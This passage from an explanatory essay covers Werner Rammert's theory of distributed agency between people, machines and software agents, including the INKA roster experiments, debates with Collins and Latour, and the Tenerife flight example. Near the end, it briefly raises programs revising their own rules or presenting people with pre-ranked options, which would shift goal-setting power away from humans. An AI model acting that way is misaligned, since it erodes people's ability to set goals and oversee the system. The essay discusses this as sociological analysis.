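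The agents all used the same language model and mostly reacted alike. They stayed on the crowded road, often explaining that the others would switch. Groups of agents averaged about 96 minutes and groups of people about 62. Mixed groups took 61.3 minutes with five agents, 61.9 with ten and 71.0 with fifteen. As with INKA's twelve family types, agents with the same inclinations got in each other's way, and the group did better once people joined. Agents built on two other model families also avoided the recommended road, but they did not get stuck on one road.

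People did better compared with agents as the number of agents in a mixed group rose. With five agents, both averaged about 61 minutes. With ten, people averaged 57.2 minutes and agents 66.5, and with fifteen, people averaged 43.5 and agents 80.2. The last result is close to what would happen if all fifteen agents took one road and the five people took the other, since the agents would need 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people 20 + 80 × 5/20 = 40. INKA's overall score averages satisfaction across the whole group, so one cannot tell from it whether people in its mixed groups also gained at the agents' expense.

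## What did Rammert conclude about people and machines acting together?

While the Berlin team was building and testing its agents, Rammert worked on a more general problem. Sociologists had no agreed way to describe what programs contributed when, for example, they and nurses settled a roster together. In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action"), Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer (2002) questioned the traditional view that people act and machines merely function, arguing that people often just follow routines and rules, while some machines can choose between several courses of action.

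Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer asked when and how people attribute action to something, rather than trying to settle whether machines can really act. The British mathematician Alan Turing had made a similar change in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a questioner can tell a machine's written answers from a person's.

### Three levels of agency

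Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer took their criteria from Giddens, whose theory had been Rammert's starting point in 1998. Giddens describes actors as able to make a difference to events, able to have acted otherwise at any point, and usually able to explain what they did. He treated these as aspects of a single concept. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer knowingly went against his intention and separated them into levels, because not every aspect matters in every situation. In *Where the action is*, an English account of their theory, Rammert (2008) calls the levels causality, contingency and intentionality.

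At the level of causality, acting means bringing about a change. A cash machine counts out money and hands it over, just as a bank clerk does, and most customers don't care which one does it. But if a customer changes their mind and wants a smaller sum in small notes, the clerk can adjust, while the machine carries on with its program.

Contingency is the ability to act otherwise. It includes responding to new circumstances, which a ticket machine fails to do if it rejects a newly introduced currency. It also includes varying one's behaviour in ways others can't easily predict. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer give the example of the shooting game Counter-Strike, whose players already found it hard to tell whether their opponents were programs or people.

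Giddens required intentional actors to be able to explain themselves. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer required only that the vocabulary of beliefs and goals serve to control or interpret the behaviour. They point to agents with a "belief, desire, intention" (BDI) design. Such a program keeps a goal until it reaches the goal or finds it unreachable, and keeps an obligation until it meets the obligation or the other party releases it. It can also tell people and other agents its goals and take theirs into account.

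Agency also varies by degree within each level:

| Level | Requirement | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Bringing about a change | Disturbing an activity briefly | Restructuring it permanently |
| Contingency | Being able to act otherwise | Choosing among a few given options | Generating new options |
| Intentionality | Control or interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals | Others attribute simple dispositions | A complex set of beliefs and goals guides behaviour |

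The level that matters depends on the situation. If customers judge a clerk only by whether they get their money, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer see no reason to judge a cash machine by a higher standard.

This scheme is better at describing kinds of agency than at ranking whole systems. INKA's agents, for example, reach the top level because they have a BDI design, but they sit low on the middle level because they could only choose among a few given moves. People outdid them partly by developing tactics.

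A sceptic could also object that "belief" and "intention" are only a programmer's labels, and that the agents would behave the same way if somebody renamed the variables. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer answer that human intentions are less solid than they seem. We infer other people's intentions from outward signs, and the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in 1940 that motives are terms people use to interpret conduct, and that these terms change with the society.

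The legal boundaries have changed too. Lawyers in the late Middle Ages and the early modern period extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies. German criminal law has recognised only since the 1970s that a mental illness without a physical cause can remove guilt.

These examples are good evidence that societies change who counts as an actor, but weaker evidence that a program's "belief" plays the same role as a person's. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer themselves noted that agents could interact with others only within narrow and largely predefined areas of meaning.

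### Between Collins and Latour

The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch denied that machines can act at all. They defined action as intended behaviour and held that "machines can merely behave". On their account, a machine can imitate only those human actions that people always carry out in the same way, not actions that depend on understanding the situation.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer replied that Collins and Kusch had assumed their conclusion in their premises, so no observation of a machine could count against it. They also found the contrast between fixed procedure and full understanding too coarse to describe programs that learn from earlier interactions and adjust to a situation. The reply shows that Collins and Kusch had not established their view by studying machines, though their premise could still be true.

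Actor-network theory goes to the other extreme. Its best-known proponents, the French scholars Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, wanted researchers to describe people and things in the same terms. Latour advised working out what a thing does by imagining what others would have to do if it weren't there. Without an automatic door closer, for example, somebody would have to shut the door after every visitor. Latour therefore counted the door closer as an "actant", something that acts.

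Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer accepted this at the level of causality and agreed that researchers should not decide in advance that only people act. They objected that actor-network theory stops at causality, and so can't distinguish a door closer from even a simple software agent that responds to its situation. They also suspected that the agency Callon and Latour found in their case studies sometimes came from the theory rather than the observations.

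In his other 2002 paper, Rammert added two criticisms of Latour's theory. Latour's actants include anything that can be the subject of a sentence, which hides differences in what they observably do. The theory also describes how people and things become tied into networks, but neglects the dealings through which those networks arise and change.

An actor-network theorist could object that the three levels bring back a ranking with people at the top, because the levels come from a theory of human action. Rammert's defence is that he applies the same scale to people, who often score low on it. In 2008 he estimated that only five per cent of human activities involve reflected intentions. He did not explain how to count such activities, so the figure is best read as an illustration.

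### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

The three levels describe what a single participant contributes, while Rammert's thesis of distributed agency concerns the whole activity. His favourite example is a charter flight to Tenerife.

Rammert concludes that the acting unit on a tourist flight is "the hybrid constellation of people, machines, and programs", rather than the pilot alone. The pilot depends on a co-pilot and on controllers on the ground. The airline chooses the route and departure time, and would not send the plane without enough paying passengers. For most of the journey an autopilot corrects height, speed and direction, and the automatic landing system sometimes prevents the pilot from intervening.

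People and machines can act together without contributing equally. An observer can check whether the pilot can still break off an automated manoeuvre, or whether a program can correct the pilot's mistake. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer point out that accident investigators already do this, using flight recorders to reconstruct what the crew, the software, the engines, the maintenance staff and air traffic control each did. Courts then divide the liability.

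This is the most convincing part of the example because it comes from an established practice with practical consequences. But investigators start from a particular accident and have detailed records. Without such a starting point, it is harder to say where the constellation ends. Rammert's list of candidates extends to the aviation industry and its plans for future infrastructure.

He did not want to apply this vocabulary to every tool. Rammert (2003), in *Technik in Aktion* ("Technology in Action"), uses drills to show where it becomes useful:

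- A hand drill is passive.
- A power drill is active, because it turns by itself at the push of a button.
- A drill that senses hard concrete and switches to hammer action is reactive.
- A tunnelling system that finds its own way through rock, within a corridor set in advance, is interactive.

Ordinary mechanical language is enough to describe the first drills on this list. Rammert thought it worthwhile to speak of agents and interaction only from the tunnelling system onwards. Above that system he placed a "transactive" level for systems that reflect on their own ends and means and change them. At the time, only human teams could do this. His 2008 version of the scale omits this level and ends with cooperating systems.

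How the parts work together also matters. In a hierarchy, a central authority divides up the work and the parts follow fixed sequences. Rammert contrasted this with what he called framed interactivity, in which participants work in parallel and adjust to each other within set limits. He drew on the American researcher Edwin Hutchins, who had studied how a warship's crew brought it into San Diego harbour after some of its navigation equipment failed. Some crew members took bearings while others plotted lines or did calculations, and a workable division of labour emerged without anyone planning it.

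INKA's shift swaps also fit this description, since people and agents bargained within the limits of the official roster and working-time law. In 2008 Rammert counted socionics among the fields that had developed such alternatives to hierarchy, but noted that designers still rarely used them.

Rammert argued in 2002 that the looser arrangement is more robust and might even be safer, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had shown how tightly organised high-risk technology produces unforeseen accidents. The INKA experiment did not test Rammert's claim, because it measured how satisfied traders were with their rosters, not how well mixed groups cope with breakdowns.

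Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also wrote that developers were trying out driverless cars only as experiments, and predicted that the future of automated driving lay in fitting the technology to the human driver. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in American cities. The concept of distributed agency is consistent with this, since it leaves open how much people and machines each contribute. For the same reason, it could not have been used to predict whether the machines' share would grow or shrink.

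### From systems to constellations

By the late 2010s Rammert distinguished three senses of "distributed". In the sociological sense, action is spread over several people, organisations and institutions. A climate summit, for example, brings together politicians, companies and scientists because none can deal with the problem alone. In the technical sense, operations are spread over several computers or loosely connected subsystems, such as the sensors, motors and controls of an automated vehicle. His own hybrid sense covers both. A "smart city" combines transport companies, residents, laws, vehicles and traffic software, and a researcher who leaves out either the social or the technical side will miss how they affect each other.

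Rammert preferred the word "constellation" to "system" for such a mixture. Engineers tend to think of a system as something they can regulate throughout, and he thought this misleading. The parts of a constellation respond to their surroundings and to one another, so nobody can strictly control the whole from one centre. Operators therefore add monitors, limits and coordinating devices, some human and some technical, to contain failures, but these make the whole more complex and create new opportunities for error.

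The INKA agents of 2003 had a small version of such a device, a program that had to confirm every swap on behalf of the hospital administration. It could stop an impermissible swap, but it was also one more component that could fail. Rammert's argument implies that designers of such controls should count the errors the controls introduce as well as the ones they prevent.

He also looked back on socionics as a case of people handing over power. He compared a software agent to an employee who may sign contracts for a company. The owner sets the task, but the employee decides how to carry it out and may not do exactly what the owner wanted. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. As long as programs follow the rules people give them, people keep the power to set goals. That power can shift once programs revise their own rules for reasons nobody can follow, or present people with options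 the programs have already ranked.

Rammert did not expect machines to seize control deliberately. He was more concerned that people would give it up for the sake of convenience.

### What the disciplines learned from each other

Rammert drew several lessons for computer scientists. Users always help to shape a technology, although fixed formats leave them less room to do so as it matures. Technical designs also tend to reinforce existing inequalities, such as those between managers and employees. Where action is distributed, it is hard to hold any single participant responsible for the outcome. The example of the accident investigators partly conflicts with this last lesson, because they do manage to apportion responsibility, though only with great effort.

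Rammert's best example of what can go wrong between disciplines predates socionics. In the 1990s, he and his colleagues followed the development of an expert system meant to rank patients waiting for heart transplants. The programmers could use only knowledge they could turn into explicit rules. When the surgeons gave an ambivalent answer, often for good reasons based on experience, the programmers pressed them until they committed to one version.

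The clinic eventually gave up on the system. Its staff had previously kept the waiting list in a card index, where they could move a card after discussing the case. Patients couldn't see how these decisions were made, but the decisions followed unwritten ideas of fairness. A written rule that moved members of parliament up five places, for example, would have been unacceptable. One surgeon who had helped develop the program kept using it privately to check his own decisions for gaps and mistakes.

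Formalisation also had benefits in socionics. Writing theories as Petri nets exposed gaps in them, and INKA's simulations showed that two overly generous agents could block each other. Both the benefits and the damage arise because a programmer has to decide cases that a sociologist or a surgeon can leave open. Some open cases are flaws in the theory, but others reflect real conflicts that people handle by negotiating. A programmer who resolves those conflicts in the code removes what the sociologist wanted to study.

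Somebody has to tell the two apart, which is a good reason for sociologists and computer scientists to work on the same model, as they did in INKA. The sociologists could raise specific objections to the model, and the computer scientists could run it.

In 2003 Rammert turned this into a general demand that engineers and social scientists decide together which activities to give to people and which to machines, and how much autonomy to give each. He argued that engineers should no longer build a system first and fit it to people afterwards, and that social scientists should no longer only criticise the result.

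### The theory today

Rammert has continued to develop the theory as AI has spread. In *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, Rammert (2025) applies it to the role of computers and AI in the digital transformation of society. He presents the approach as "post-ANT", a successor to actor-network theory, and so continues the dispute with Latour.

The book's main question is how "autonomy and control are distributed and attributed across diverse agencies". "Attributed" reflects the 2002 position that agency depends partly on what participants do and partly on what others credit them with. Rammert now describes society as arising from interactions between its human, material and digital sides, which broadens the earlier example of people, machines and programs on the flight to Tenerife.
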